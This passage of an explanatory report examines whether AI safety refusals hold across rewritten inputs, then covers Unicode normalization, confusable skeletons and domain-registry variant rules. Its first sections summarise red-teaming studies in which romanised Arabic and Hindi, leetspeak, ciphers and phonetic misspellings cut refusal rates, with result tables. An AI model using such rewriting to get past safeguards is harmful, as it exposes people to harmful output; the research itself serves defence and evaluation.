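Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, defend the opposite view. Their three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages and 43.9% in six languages with little training text, such as Khmer and Swahili. To see whether the models still registered the harm, they looked at internal activity, which a model represents as a long list of numbers h(x) for each prompt x. They averaged these numbers over harmful prompts (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_N) in the ten widely used languages, and scored every prompt along the line between the two averages:

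**harmfulness score(x) = h(x) · v, where v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖**

In most of the 23 languages tested, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts in the rarer languages had lower scores overall, so fewer of them scored high enough for the models to refuse. Adding more of v to the models' internal activity restored many refusals. The models therefore had some information about harm that they did not use.

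This does not show that the models understood the requests. Recognising one alarming word in a Khmer sentence could raise the score even if the model did not know what the user wanted. Aziz and colleagues also counted only refusals, so their figures do not separate harmful replies from irrelevant ones.

### Testing whether a model can read what it does not answer

Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, measured comprehension separately from the reply. The experiment used ten open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and 200 harmful requests, each in three pairs of forms:

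- Arabic, and Arabizi, the informal spelling of Arabic in Latin letters and digits
- Hindi in its usual Devanagari script, and in ITRANS, a formal scheme for writing it in Latin letters
- English, and leetspeak, which puts digits in place of some letters

Each pair tests a different explanation. Arabizi has no standard spelling, so a model can only learn it from examples. ITRANS follows fixed rules, and leetspeak leaves the language unchanged. A judge model sorted the replies, with these average results:

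| Form | Refusal | Off-topic reply | On-topic answer | Unusable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Arabizi | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in ITRANS | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| English | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

When rewriting a request stopped a model from refusing, the model usually gave an off-topic reply instead. Only 1.0% of all 12,000 replies contained specific, usable harmful content, and no model exceeded 4.5% on any rewritten form. Most replies were cut off after 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), but a smaller run with a 256-token limit gave a similar rate of 1.5%.

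These results help interpret the near-total failure of small models on romanised Hindi, described in the previous section. In Bin Safi's test, Llama-3.1-8B likewise did not refuse 91% of the requests in ITRANS, but only 25.5% of its replies were on-topic answers and only 4.5% contained usable harmful content.

To measure comprehension, Bin Safi showed each model a rewritten request with four similarly worded possible meanings and recorded the probability it gave to each answer letter. The model wrote no reply, so it could not refuse. Each question appeared four times with the right answer in a different position, because small models tend to favour a particular letter. A control question checked whether the model could pick out an exact copy of a text. Six of the 18 combinations of model and form failed this check and were excluded.

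In the other 12, the models identified the right meaning 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points more often than they refused or answered the request. For example, Qwen3-4B identified 78.5% of the Arabizi requests but refused or answered only 4% of them. When the four options were in English, so models could not succeed by matching sounds between scripts, the difference was 15.0 to 53.5 points.

The smaller differences are overstated, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly for 42% of the Arabizi requests. If it either knew the answer or guessed at random, it knew about 23%, which is close to the 20% it refused or answered. After this correction, the difference is still large for the three Qwen models, which supply nine of the 12 combinations. The result is therefore strong for Qwen and tentative for other families. Recognising a meaning among four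 options is also easier than working it out unaided.

Models refused only 18% of the requests whose meaning they had identified, and 8% of those they had not. To make the reading step explicit, Bin Safi had five models convert each rewritten request back into its usual script, then gave each model its own conversion as a new request. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations, stayed level in one and fell in three. Gemma-3-4B refused 34% of the ITRANS requests directly and 86% after converting them, close to its 100% in Devanagari.

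The gains were largest where the conversion was accurate. They never exceeded 10 points on Arabizi, and Llama-3.2-3B converted leetspeak so badly that its refusals fell from 74% to 42%. A bad conversion can also remove the harm from a request, as when some models turned a harmful word into a harmless Arabic phrase and then answered the resulting question.

Bin Safi concludes that neither explanation is right as it stands. The models could often work out what a rewritten request meant when a prompt asked them to, which counts against a simple inability to read. But they rarely gave the harmful answers one would expect if they had understood the requests and only failed to refuse. They seem not to have worked out the meaning when replying normally.

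### Misspellings that models do understand

Other rewritten requests do get relevant, harmful answers. In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) studied the mix of Hindi and English common in Indian text messages, which is written in Latin letters and spells words by sound, such as "dezain" for "design". They rewrote 460 harmful requests as hypothetical scenarios in English, then in the mix, and then in the mix with the sensitive words misspelt. A judge model scored whether each reply was harmful and, unless it was a refusal, whether it was relevant.

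| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, mixture | Harmful, mixture with misspellings | Relevant when not refused, with misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 24.8% | 49.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 34.3% | 62.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.5% | 65.0% | 54.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6% | 74.1% | 68.0% | 74.5% |

Failure to read cannot explain the result for GPT-4o mini and Llama, because nearly all of their replies that weren't refusals addressed the request. Aswal and Jaiswal trace the problem to tokenization, the step that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. A familiar word such as "hate" is a single token, but its misspelling breaks into fragments that mean nothing alone. In examples from Llama, the ordinary word contributed strongly to a refusal, while the fragments contributed little. Aswal and Jaiswal chose these examples from requests where misspelling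 had worked, so they illustrate the explanation but don't show how often it holds.

They also trained a simple classifier at each of Llama's layers, the successive stages of its processing, to separate harmful from harmless English prompts, then applied these classifiers unchanged to the misspelt mixture. Accuracy was no better than chance at the input, about 99% from layer 7 to layer 17, and back to chance by layer 24. Llama's internal representations of the two forms appear to agree in the middle layers and diverge later. After layer 17, Llama may still represent harm in a form that the English classifiers cannot use. Some of the divergence may also come from the Hindi rather than the misspellings, because the comparison was with English.

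As a repair, Aswal and Jaiswal left everything up to layer 17 unchanged and retrained the later layers to treat both versions of a prompt alike. The training minimised the sum of two differences:

**average of [1 − cos(h_English, h_misspelt)] + τ² · KL(p_English ‖ p_misspelt)**

The first term compares the model's internal states for the two versions, averaged over the retrained layers. In the second, p is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, KL measures how far one such set is from another, and τ is a smoothing factor, here 2. Training kept the English version fixed as the target and moved the misspelt version towards it. On 521 further requests that a program had misspelt, harmful replies fell from 46% to 22%, and 91% of the replies that were not refusals remained relevant. The retraining used no examples labelled as requests to refuse, so the middle layers must have kept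 enough information for the later ones to refuse more often. Aswal and Jaiswal do not report whether the repaired model also refused more harmless requests.

### Reading a text is not the same as carrying it out

A user may also just want to know what an encoded text says. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) therefore separate two parts of safety. Instruction refusal means rejecting a harmful request in an obscured form, and generation safety means not producing harmful text, even when the instruction looks harmless. They asked five models from 2024 to decode texts in nine ciphers, but not to follow any instructions in them.

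On average across the four easiest ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 71% of harmless texts, 46% of harmful instructions and 51% of the opening lines of harmful answers. For GPT-4o the figures were 48%, 42% and 47%. Maskey and colleagues count the lower rate for harmful instructions as over-refusal, since decoding a question does not answer it. They would prefer a system to notice the harm, decode the text, and withhold only harmful output. But exact decoding is an indirect measure of refusal, because a model can also make mistakes, and some outputs had only one word wrong.

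The models also differed widely in what they could read. On a three-place letter shift, Claude had a combined decoding accuracy score of 0.99, GPT-4o 0.96 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.19. On six of the nine ciphers, no model scored above 0.12. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only forms that occur in their training text.

A newer model can read at least one form of writing that is probably rare. In *CyrillicQA*, Thureck and Rüdian (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 790 English questions about common misconceptions, each with two possible answers. It answered 91.1% correctly in ordinary spelling, 90.5% in the phonetic alphabet that linguists use, and 82.9% when Cyrillic letters spelt out the English sounds. OpenAI may have trained the model on these questions, and guessing would get half right, but 82.9% is hard to reach without reading much of the text. The questions were harmless, so the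 experiment shows only that the model could make a safety decision about a request written this way.

### The requirement grows with what a model can read

Invariance therefore has to take account of the model. For a model m, the requirement becomes:

**if x and y carry the same request, and m can recover it from both, then m should give both the same verdict**

Among the inputs that m can read, "carries the same request" is still an equivalence relation. But a successor that can read more forms has larger equivalence classes, so its developer has more inputs to cover. These classes grow faster than the number of individual forms, because users can combine forms. If a model can read ten transformations and any two of them in sequence, its developer also has to cover 90 ordered pairs of different transformations.

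A separate guard model needs to understand whatever the model it protects can understand. Wei and colleagues call this "safety-capability parity". A filter that cannot decode base64 cannot flag a base64 request, even if the main model understands it. Maskey and colleagues found something similar with Llama Guard, which hardly changed GPT-4o's results when it checked only the enciphered inputs.

A model that can read more rewritten requests doesn't necessarily fail on more of them. In Bin Safi's experiment, the models that engaged with more harmless Arabizi requests also refused more harmful ones, with a correlation of 0.96 across the ten models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports that models that understood more Nigerian Pidgin gave fewer harmful answers in it (a correlation of −0.76). Yet Gemma-3-27B, the largest model that Bin Safi tested, had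 the highest rate of usable harmful replies in Arabizi, at 4.0%, even though it also refused more of the harmful requests than any other model. A model that understands a harmful request can refuse it because it is harmful or can help with it, and safety training affects which it does.

A model that only partly understands a request may still give a harmful reply. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models on spoken requests that switched between languages. Compliance with harmless requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and irrelevant or uncomprehending replies to them rose from 4.6% to 16.7%, so the models understood less. But harmful compliance rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. Gemma and Mistral also gave many harmful replies to misspelt requests that they had partly misunderstood. A developer therefore cannot exempt a form of rewriting just because the model often misreads it. The requirement still applies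 to any requests whose meaning the model recovers.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared refusals when different parts of a prompt were in another language, then repeated the analysis using only requests that Gemini could recover. The estimated difference changed from 5.3 to 4.6 percentage points in Spanish and from 5.3 to 6.0 in Chinese. This restriction can bias the comparison because translation affects which requests a model can recover. If the recovered requests are mostly blunt and simple, which may also make them the easiest to refuse, the restricted comparison will make the model look more consistent than it is.

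## How does Unicode decide that two strings are the same?

Deciding whether two requests mean the same thing takes judgement, but for some changes to the characters alone, Unicode has rules that a program can apply exactly. Two strings are canonically equivalent if they are different ways of storing the same text. They are compatibility equivalent if any other differences are only in things like the style of the letters, and confusable if they look alike.

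### Different ways of storing the same character

The letter é has its own code point, U+00E9. Software can also store it as two code points, the letter e (U+0065) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301), which attaches to the letter before it. The two sequences look the same and mean the same thing, so Unicode defines them as canonically equivalent.

A program tests for this by normalization, which means converting text to a standard form. One form, NFD, splits characters into their parts, so both versions of é become U+0065 U+0301. Another, NFC, then puts the parts back together where it can, so both become U+00E9. Two strings are canonically equivalent exactly when they have the same NFD, which is also when they have the same NFC, so either can serve as the canonical form.

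If a letter has a dot above and a dot below, software can store the dots in either order, but NFD always puts the lower dot (U+0323) before the upper one (U+0307). Normalization also replaces the kelvin sign (U+212A) with an ordinary K (U+004B) and the ohm sign (U+2126) with the Greek capital omega (U+03A9).

According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode 18.0.0*, nobody can change a property that affects a character's normalization once a version containing that character has been released. So a developer who promises the same verdict for canonically equivalent inputs knows exactly which inputs the promise covers, and later versions of Unicode will not change that for existing characters.

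### Different styles of the same character

Unicode also contains full-width letters, which line up neatly with Chinese characters, and several complete alphabets in bold, italic and other styles for use in mathematics. These have their own code points, and NFD and NFC leave them alone. A further form, NFKC, replaces them with ordinary letters:

| Text | Code points | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| egg | U+0065 U+0067 U+0067 | egg |
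| ｅｇｇ (full-width) | U+FF45 U+FF47 U+FF47 | egg |
| 𝐞𝐠𝐠 (mathematical bold) | U+1D41E U+1D420 U+1D420 | egg |

Two strings with the same NFKC form are compatibility equivalent. This is still an equivalence relation with a canonical form, but converting a string to that form can change its meaning. For example, NFKC turns superscript digits into ordinary ones, so "What is 2⁵?" becomes "What is 25?" A chat system should be willing to answer both questions, but the answers differ.

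Some designers have avoided NFKC for this reason. The developer paultendo reports in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* that the programming language Rust normalizes names to NFC instead. Mathematicians may want to use the Greek letter π and its variant ϖ for different quantities in the same program, and NFKC would turn both into π.

Neither kind of equivalence covers lookalikes from other alphabets. The Cyrillic а (U+0430) is a separate letter, not a style of the Latin a (U+0061), so all of these forms leave it unchanged.

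### The skeleton algorithm

Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), covers lookalikes. It is meant to protect identifiers, which are strings that each name one particular thing, such as domain names and variable names in programs. It was not designed for whole sentences, and some of the difficulties below are worse for them.

The method depends on a table that gives many characters a prototype, meaning one or more characters that stand for how it looks. The prototype of the Cyrillic а is the Latin a. The prototype of œ (U+0153) is the two letters "oe", and that of m is "rn". A character without an entry is its own prototype. To compute a string's skeleton, a program takes four steps:

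1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete the invisible characters that Unicode classes as ignorable by default.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, because the prototypes may have brought in accents in a non-standard order.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. Suppose somebody writes "paypal" with a Cyrillic а in place of each Latin a:

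| Stage | Code points |
|---|---|
| Input | U+0070 U+0430 U+0079 U+0070 U+0430 U+006C |
| After step 1 | no change, since none of these characters has parts |
| After step 2 | no change, since none of them is invisible |
| After step 3 | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C |
| After step 4 | no change |

The forgery's skeleton is "paypal" in Latin letters. The genuine "paypal" passes through all four steps unchanged, so it has the same skeleton and the two strings are confusable. Adding a zero-width space to the forgery would not change its skeleton, because step 2 would delete the space.

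Comparing skeletons is fast because a program can store the skeletons of all existing names, compute the skeleton of each new name, and look it up. *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39* describes a proposed addition to the GCC compiler that works this way. The addition computes the skeleton of every new identifier and warns the programmer if a different identifier already has the same skeleton.

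### Which scripts the two strings use

The Unicode Consortium divides confusable pairs according to their scripts. For each string, a program finds the scripts that all the characters share. For "scope" in ordinary letters, the shared scripts include Latin. The forged "paypal" has no shared script, because four of its letters are Latin and two are Cyrillic. Digits and most punctuation belong to every script, so they do not affect the result. Japanese mixes Chinese characters with two sets of its own, but Unicode counts the combination as one writing system.

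Two confusable strings are single-script confusables if they have a script in common. For example, Unicode has a single character for "lj" (U+01C9), so a writer can store the Croatian word "ljeto" (summer) as four code points or five, all of them Latin. "Circle" and "Circ1e", with the digit 1, are another pair.

If the strings have no script in common, they are mixed-script confusables, like the two versions of "paypal". Some of these pairs are also whole-script confusables, which means that each string is consistent on its own. "Scope" is the standard's example:

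| Script | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | s U+0073 | c U+0063 | o U+006F | p U+0070 | e U+0065 |
| Cyrillic | ѕ U+0455 | с U+0441 | о U+043E | р U+0440 | е U+0435 |

A program that looks for words with mixed scripts will catch the forged "paypal" but not "ѕсоре", which uses only Cyrillic letters. The program could instead check whether a string has any whole-script confusable (a lookalike written entirely in another script), but so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike that this check would flag many legitimate words.

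The word "circle", for instance, has a Cyrillic lookalike. The Unicode Consortium considers the Latin version appropriate in circle.com and the Cyrillic one appropriate under .рф, Russia's Cyrillic top-level domain. A browser might warn its user if the two were swapped. A name's characters alone therefore don't always show whether it is suspicious. The standard also grades names by which scripts they mix, and browsers have their own versions of these grades.

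### Resemblance does not carry along a chain

As with similarity of meaning, one character may look like a second, and the second like a third, while the first and third are easy to tell apart. But if two strings each have the same skeleton as a third, they must have the same skeleton as each other. The same is true of any method that reduces each string to one form and compares the forms, so no such method can exactly reproduce human judgements of resemblance.

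The people who compiled the table started with pairs of characters that look alike. They used programs to find characters with identical shapes in the same font, and they collected lists from volunteers, including native speakers of languages with different writing systems. They dropped a pair only if the two characters were always visibly different at common sizes, so a pair that looks alike in some fonts could stay. Then, if x was confusable with y, and y with z, they made x confusable with z.

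The data record where this happened. One chain has three characters:

- ⲥ (U+2CA5), a Coptic letter
- ϲ (U+03F2), a form of the Greek letter sigma
- c (U+0063), the Latin letter

The Coptic letter resembles the Greek one, which resembles the Latin one, so the table gives the Coptic letter the prototype c. The Cyrillic с (U+0441) has the same prototype, so the Coptic and Cyrillic letters are confusable even though no entry in the table compares them directly. Chaining resemblances does little harm here because all four characters look similar.

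The letters i (U+0069) and dotless ı (U+0131) are a more doubtful case. They look the same with an acute accent, which replaces the dot, so the table treats them as equivalent everywhere, even without an accent. But they are different letters in Turkish, where "kır" means countryside and "kir" means dirt. The Unicode Consortium accepts such results because it considers transitivity important enough in practice, though it says the test may be "overly inclusive" in some cases.

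A few new entries can create many confusable pairs. Scherer and Hadley (2026), in *UTC #186 properties feedback & recommendations*, describe additions for dandas, the upright strokes that end sentences in Hindi and several other languages. People who submitted data to another Unicode project had sometimes confused dandas with the vertical bar (U+007C). The working group mapped 14 dandas and similar characters to the bar. It notes that characters with the same target are also confusable with one another, so the 14 entries create 105 confusable pairs among 15 characters. In 91 of those pairs, the two characters are confusable only because both map to the bar.

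The alternative is to measure how close two characters look. The Unicode Consortium considered this but found that it would need much more computation and better data. A company called Whisper has published roughly this kind of data in *visual-confusables (v1.0)*, which rates each pair of characters separately for the fonts of Chrome on Android, Safari on Apple devices, and Edge on Windows. Of 2,402 pairs, only 400 are confusable in all three. If A is confusable with B and B with C, Whisper deliberately does not pair A with C automatically, because doing so would add pairs that do not look alike.

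This is closer to what people see, but without the skeleton, a program has no single standard version of each name to compare. To check a new name against a million existing ones, it would have to compare the name with each of them, or generate all the name's lookalikes and search for those.

The table also misses lookalikes. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo ranks candidates by how similar their images are. The top candidate, a letter from Latin inscriptions (U+A7FE), is almost identical to a lowercase l, with a similarity of 0.998.

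The table's format can't represent some lookalikes. The Tamil letters ஶ (U+0BB6) and ஸ (U+0BB8) are normally easy to tell apart, but writers can use either in the word "shri", and on some common systems the two spellings look exactly the same. Each entry in the table maps a single character to its lookalike, so the table can't mark the two spellings as confusable without also marking the two letters as confusable everywhere else.

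### The direction of the text

Computers store Hebrew and Arabic in the order in which people read them, and the display software arranges the letters from right to left. When a line mixes directions, strings that are stored in different orders can look the same on the screen. The standard gives this example, in which the two Hebrew letters carry different marks that look alike:

| String | Order in storage | Order on screen in left-to-right text |
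|---|---|---|
| First | Latin A, 1, <, Hebrew shin with a dot | A, 1, <, shin with a dot |
| Second | Greek Α, Hebrew shin with a dot, >, 1 | Α, 1, <, shin with a dot |

In the second string, the software displays everything after the Greek letter from right to left and flips the > so that it looks like <. In right-to-left text, the arrangement changes again and the two strings look different.

The full algorithm therefore puts the characters in the order they would appear on screen before taking the four steps. This makes no difference to "paypal", because none of its letters run from right to left. In general, though, whether two strings are confusable depends on where a reader will see them. When the direction is unknown, the standard assumes left to right.

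### Invisible characters that change words

Step 2 deletes characters that some languages need. In Persian, for example, the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) can turn one word into another:

| Code points | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 U+0627 U+06CC | "names of" |
| U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 U+200C U+0627 U+06CC | "a letter" |

The two words have the same skeleton because step 2 deletes the only code point that distinguishes them. A Persian reader can still see the difference, because the fourth letter of the second word does not connect to the fifth.

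The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka needs the zero-width joiner (U+200D). Without it, the letters of "Sri" don't combine properly, and the Unicode Consortium calls the result unacceptable. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is likewise wrong without the zero-width non-joiner, which has the opposite effect.

Since version 15.0, Unicode's general rules for secure identifiers have excluded both characters. Systems meant to support natural spelling can allow them in limited places, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect. But Tamil needs a joiner in only one specific case, so most of the Tamil sequences that these rules permit look the same as they would without the joiner.

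Excluding these invisible characters may be tolerable for names, since a person can choose another name, but a user who wants a Persian sentence translated can't substitute a different sentence. If a chat system deletes every invisible character before translating, it may translate a different word from the one the user wrote. A safe clean-up has to recognise where the joiners belong, which depends on the script.

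### Two tables that disagree

Many systems use both NFKC and the confusables table, and the two sometimes give different answers for the same character. In the original version of the long list, paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, compared the prototype of each character with its NFKC form in lower case, using Unicode 16.0:

| Characters | Number | Prototype | NFKC form in lower case |
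|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ, U+017F), common in old printing | 1 | f | s |
| Styles of capital I, such as 𝐈 (U+1D408) | 16 | l | i |
| Styles of zero, such as 𝟎 (U+1D7CE) | 7 | letter O | 0 |
| Styles of one, such as 𝟏 (U+1D7CF) | 7 | l | 1 |

The article called the confusables entries wrong for any system that normalizes first. In *Unicode ships one confusable map*, paultendo withdrew this claim because the entries correctly record what the characters look like. The skeleton algorithm uses NFD, which leaves these characters unchanged, and no system in paultendo's survey feeds NFKC output directly into the confusables table.

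The disagreement also has less effect than you might expect from the number 31. An ordinary 0 has the prototype O and an ordinary 1 has the prototype l, so a styled zero or one gets the same skeleton whether or not the program runs NFKC first. The same is true of a styled capital I, unless the program converts it to lower case before computing the skeleton. The chat server Ergo computes the skeleton before converting to lower case, because the conversion would lose information about how the characters look.

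NFKC maps the long s (ſ) to "s" because it is a form of that letter, while the skeleton maps it to "f" because it looks like one. Suppose someone registers the username "ſteve" when a user named "steve" already exists. A program that runs NFKC before computing the skeleton gets "steve" and finds the clash. A program that computes the skeleton directly gets "fteve" and misses it.

Canonically equivalent characters, such as the two forms of é, are also compatibility equivalent and confusable. But ſ and s are compatibility equivalent without being confusable, so the three relations are not successively wider versions of one rule.

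Combining the rules causes a further problem. Suppose a developer treats two strings as the same if either rule relates them. Compatibility equivalence relates s to ſ, and confusability relates ſ to f. By transitivity, s becomes the same as f, and "sun" the same as "fun", although neither rule alone relates these two words. A developer who wants the benefits of both rules therefore has to run them as separate checks, or choose an order and accept what it misses.

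In February 2026 paultendo reported the 31 characters to Unicode and asked for an explanation in the standard, but did not ask for changes to the entries. The report is in the Unicode Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540*.

### What a skeleton is for

A skeleton is useful only for comparison with another skeleton, because the conversion can garble even ordinary English. The prototype of m is "rn", and those of 1 and 0 are l and O, so the skeleton of "room 101" is "roorn lOl". The results are stranger for Cyrillic text, because many letters turn into Latin ones and others do not. For example, the Russian word "сор" (litter) has the skeleton "cop".

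The Unicode Consortium therefore tells developers not to display skeletons to users or treat them as a normalized version of a name. It likens a skeleton to a hash code, a short value that programs use to compare data quickly. If a new name has the same skeleton as an existing one, a registration system can reject the new name or ask for a review, but it should not replace the name with its skeleton.

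Skeletons are therefore useful to a safety system only for comparing inputs, whereas other canonical forms can also be used for judging them. The system can use skeletons to check whether a word in a request looks like a word on a list. But a guard model that received the skeleton of a whole request would be reading damaged English, or a mixture of Russian and Latin letters. NFC text is safe to judge because NFC keeps the text intact, and NFKC text is nearly always safe to judge too.

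### Changes between versions

Skeletons can also go out of date, because the Unicode Consortium may give a character a different prototype in a new version of the table. Two systems can therefore exchange skeletons only if they use the same version, and software that stores skeletons has to recompute them all whenever it updates the table. Before version 7.0, errors in producing the table also meant that taking the skeleton of a skeleton sometimes changed it again, which should never happen with a canonical form.

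In May, ahead of Unicode 18, the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced significant revisions to the confusables data. Many of them don't change the results. The old table had entries for many characters that never appear in NFD, including the kelvin and ohm signs and a long list of Chinese characters. Step 1 replaces these characters before the program consults the table, so their entries were never used, and the new version omits them.

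Two of the removed entries were misleading. The table listed Ȧ, with a dot, as confusable with Å, with a ring. But Scherer and Hadley explain that the algorithm splits each letter into an A and a mark, and does not treat the dot and the ring as confusable. The algorithm had therefore always treated the two letters as different.

Other revisions change results. The Unicode Consortium worked through part of a large backlog of public suggestions, giving priority to characters that its security rules allow in identifiers. The dandas are among the additions. If a system stored the skeleton of a string containing a Hindi danda before the change, that skeleton no longer matches the one the new table produces for the same string.

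Normalization, by contrast, went through the same update almost untouched. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists no significant changes to it.

Software may also add or remove entries and still conform to the standard, as long as its developer lists the changes precisely. For example, Ergo leaves out the entry that maps m to "rn" because it caused too many false alarms. A requirement to give "the same verdict for all confusable inputs" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a version of the table, any changes to it, and the direction of the text.

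## How did domain registries decide which names were too alike, and what did it cost?

A skeleton can show that two domain names look alike, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it. Registries are well placed to decide, because each one keeps a complete list of the names under its top-level domain (its zone) and can refuse a new name before anyone uses it. Their decision is also easier than a chat system developer's, because they only have to judge whether a new name is too close to one that somebody else holds, without working out what the buyer intends.

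The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain name system and has contracts with the registries of generic domains such as .com. Country registries, such as those for .de (Germany) and .at (Austria), set their own rules and can treat ICANN's guidelines as advice.

### Which characters a name may contain

The simplest tool is a list of permitted characters. ICANN's *Guidelines for the Implementation of Internationalized Domain Names Version 4.1* (2022) require a registry to publish the code points it accepts for each script or language, and to refuse any name that contains others. A list for Danish might include æ, ø and å but no Cyrillic letters, so a registry applying it would refuse "paypal" spelled with a Cyrillic а. Registries had published more than 11,000 of these lists by June 2025, according to ICANN (2025).

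A registry that supports several scripts also needs a rule against mixing them. The guidelines require all the characters in a name to come from one script, except in languages that normally combine several, such as Japanese. Character lists for Chinese, Japanese and Korean commonly include the letters a to z. The Unicode Consortium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) FAQ* gives SONY日本.com as an example of a harmless mixture. The ban does not stop names written entirely in one script that look like names in another, such as the Cyrillic "ѕсоре", which looks like the English word "scope". The guidelines only encourage registries to add further restrictions for these names.

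Some characters are acceptable only in certain places. Catalan puts a raised dot between two l's, as in "col·legi" (school), but elsewhere in a name the dot could look like punctuation. *Representing Label Generation Rulesets Using XML* (Davies and Freytag, 2016) defines a standard file format for registries' rules, and one of its examples accepts the dot only between two l's.

### Names that belong together

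These rules apply to one name at a time. To compare names, a registry declares some characters to be variants of each other. For example, the Armenian հ (U+0570), the Cyrillic һ (U+04BB) and the Latin h (U+0068) look identical, so a registry can make them variants. Once someone holds a name containing one of these letters, nobody else can register the same name with another of the letters in its place.

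Freytag (2017), in *Guidance on Designing Label Generation Rulesets (LGRs) Supporting Variant Labels*, treats "is a variant of" as an equivalence relation, so if A is a variant of B and B is a variant of C, A must also be a variant of C. Resemblance alone doesn't meet this requirement, because A can resemble B and B can resemble C without A resembling C. Unicode's confusables table adds the missing pairs, whereas Freytag excludes partial resemblance and accepts only characters that look effectively identical or that readers treat as the same in meaning.

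This keeps the rule narrow, so other procedures have to deal with names that are merely similar. ICANN's guidelines note that even the plain characters l and 1 are confusable, and that once a name is registered, complaints about them often go to dispute procedures, which can draw on trademark law.

Registries check for clashes much as they would with skeletons, but they use one character from each set of variants in place of the prototype.

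A registry's two main choices for each variant of a name are to block it, so that nobody can have it, or to reserve it for the owner of the original. The choice can depend on which name was registered first, even though the two names count as the same in both directions. In a case Freytag describes, someone who registers an accented name may also have the unaccented version, because people often leave accents out when they type. But if someone registers the unaccented name first, the registry blocks the accented ones.

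### Simplified and traditional Chinese

Mainland China writes many Chinese characters in a simplified form, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use the traditional one. A company may want both versions of its name to lead to its website, so a registry might reserve the variant instead of blocking it.

Davies and Freytag work through an example from the table of the .asia registry, in which 乾, 亁, 干, 幹, 榦 and 漧 are all variants of each other. Suppose someone applies for the two-character name 乾亁. With six choices for each character, there are 36 ways to write it:

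| Name | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 乾亁 | As the applicant wrote it | Available to the applicant |
| 乾干 | Simplified | Available to the applicant |
| 干干 | Simplified | Available to the applicant |
| 乾乾 | Traditional | Available to the applicant |
| 干乾 | Mixture of simplified and traditional | Blocked |
| The other 31 | Various | Blocked |

To get this result, the registry labels each substitution as "simplified", "traditional", "both" or "blocked". It offers a variant only if all its substitutions are simplified or all are traditional, with "both" counting as either. Without this rule, the applicant could also get 干乾, which mixes the two systems.

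The set also contains pairs of characters that are linked only through others. The simplified character 干 replaced both 乾 (dry) and 幹 (trunk), which are different words in traditional writing. Both are variants of 干, and the relation is transitive, so they must also be variants of each other. When someone owns a name containing 乾, the registry blocks the same name with 幹, and nobody can register it, including the owner. Keeping the relation transitive therefore blocks some names that no reader would have confused.

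### Rules for top-level domains

The strictest rules apply to the root zone, the list of top-level domains, because a mistake there affects every name underneath. According to ICANN's *Root Zone LGR Project*, a panel for each script proposes which characters to accept and which of them are variants, and a separate panel of experts then checks the proposals against each other and combines them. The current version dates from September 2025 and covers 27 scripts, according to NicNames' *ICANN Releases Version 6 of Root Zone Label Generation Rules* (2025).

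ICANN's *Next Round Applicant Guidebook* (2024) states the principle behind the rules, that the domain name system is "for identifiers, not for writing a language or its literature". This limits English too, because a domain name can't include the apostrophe in "can't", even though "cant" is a different word.

Even these rules keep changing. ICANN (2025) records that, during the consultation on version 6, a member of one script panel supported making a nasal sign in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, a variant of the corresponding Bengali sign. In May 2026, ICANN proposed more variants between scripts for Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada, in its *Second-Level Reference Label Generation Rules (LGRs)* (2026). These were needed because ICANN had written rules for another script that shares characters with the one used for Inuktitut. Adding a script can therefore change which names count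 as the same in scripts a registry already supports.

### How ß stopped being the same as ss

The standard for internationalized domain names has changed which strings count as the same. IDNA2003 converted the German letter ß to "ss" before looking up a name, so faß.de and fass.de were always the same site. Its replacement, IDNA2008, approved in 2010, made ß a separate letter.

The original rule came from Unicode's method for ignoring capitalization. The usual capital form of both ß and ss is SS, so the rule treated ß and ss as the same. But some German words differ only in whether they use ß or ss, such as "Maße" (measurements) and "Masse" (mass).

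Treating ß as a separate letter doesn't suit every German speaker either. The Swiss always write ss, and a spelling reform in the 1990s changed ß to ss in many words in Germany and Austria, so that "Schloß" (castle) became "Schloss".

Three other characters changed at the same time:

| Character | IDNA2003 | IDNA2008 |
|---|---|---|
| ß (U+00DF) | Converted to ss | A separate letter |
| ς (U+03C2), the form of the Greek sigma at the end of a word | Converted to σ | A separate letter |
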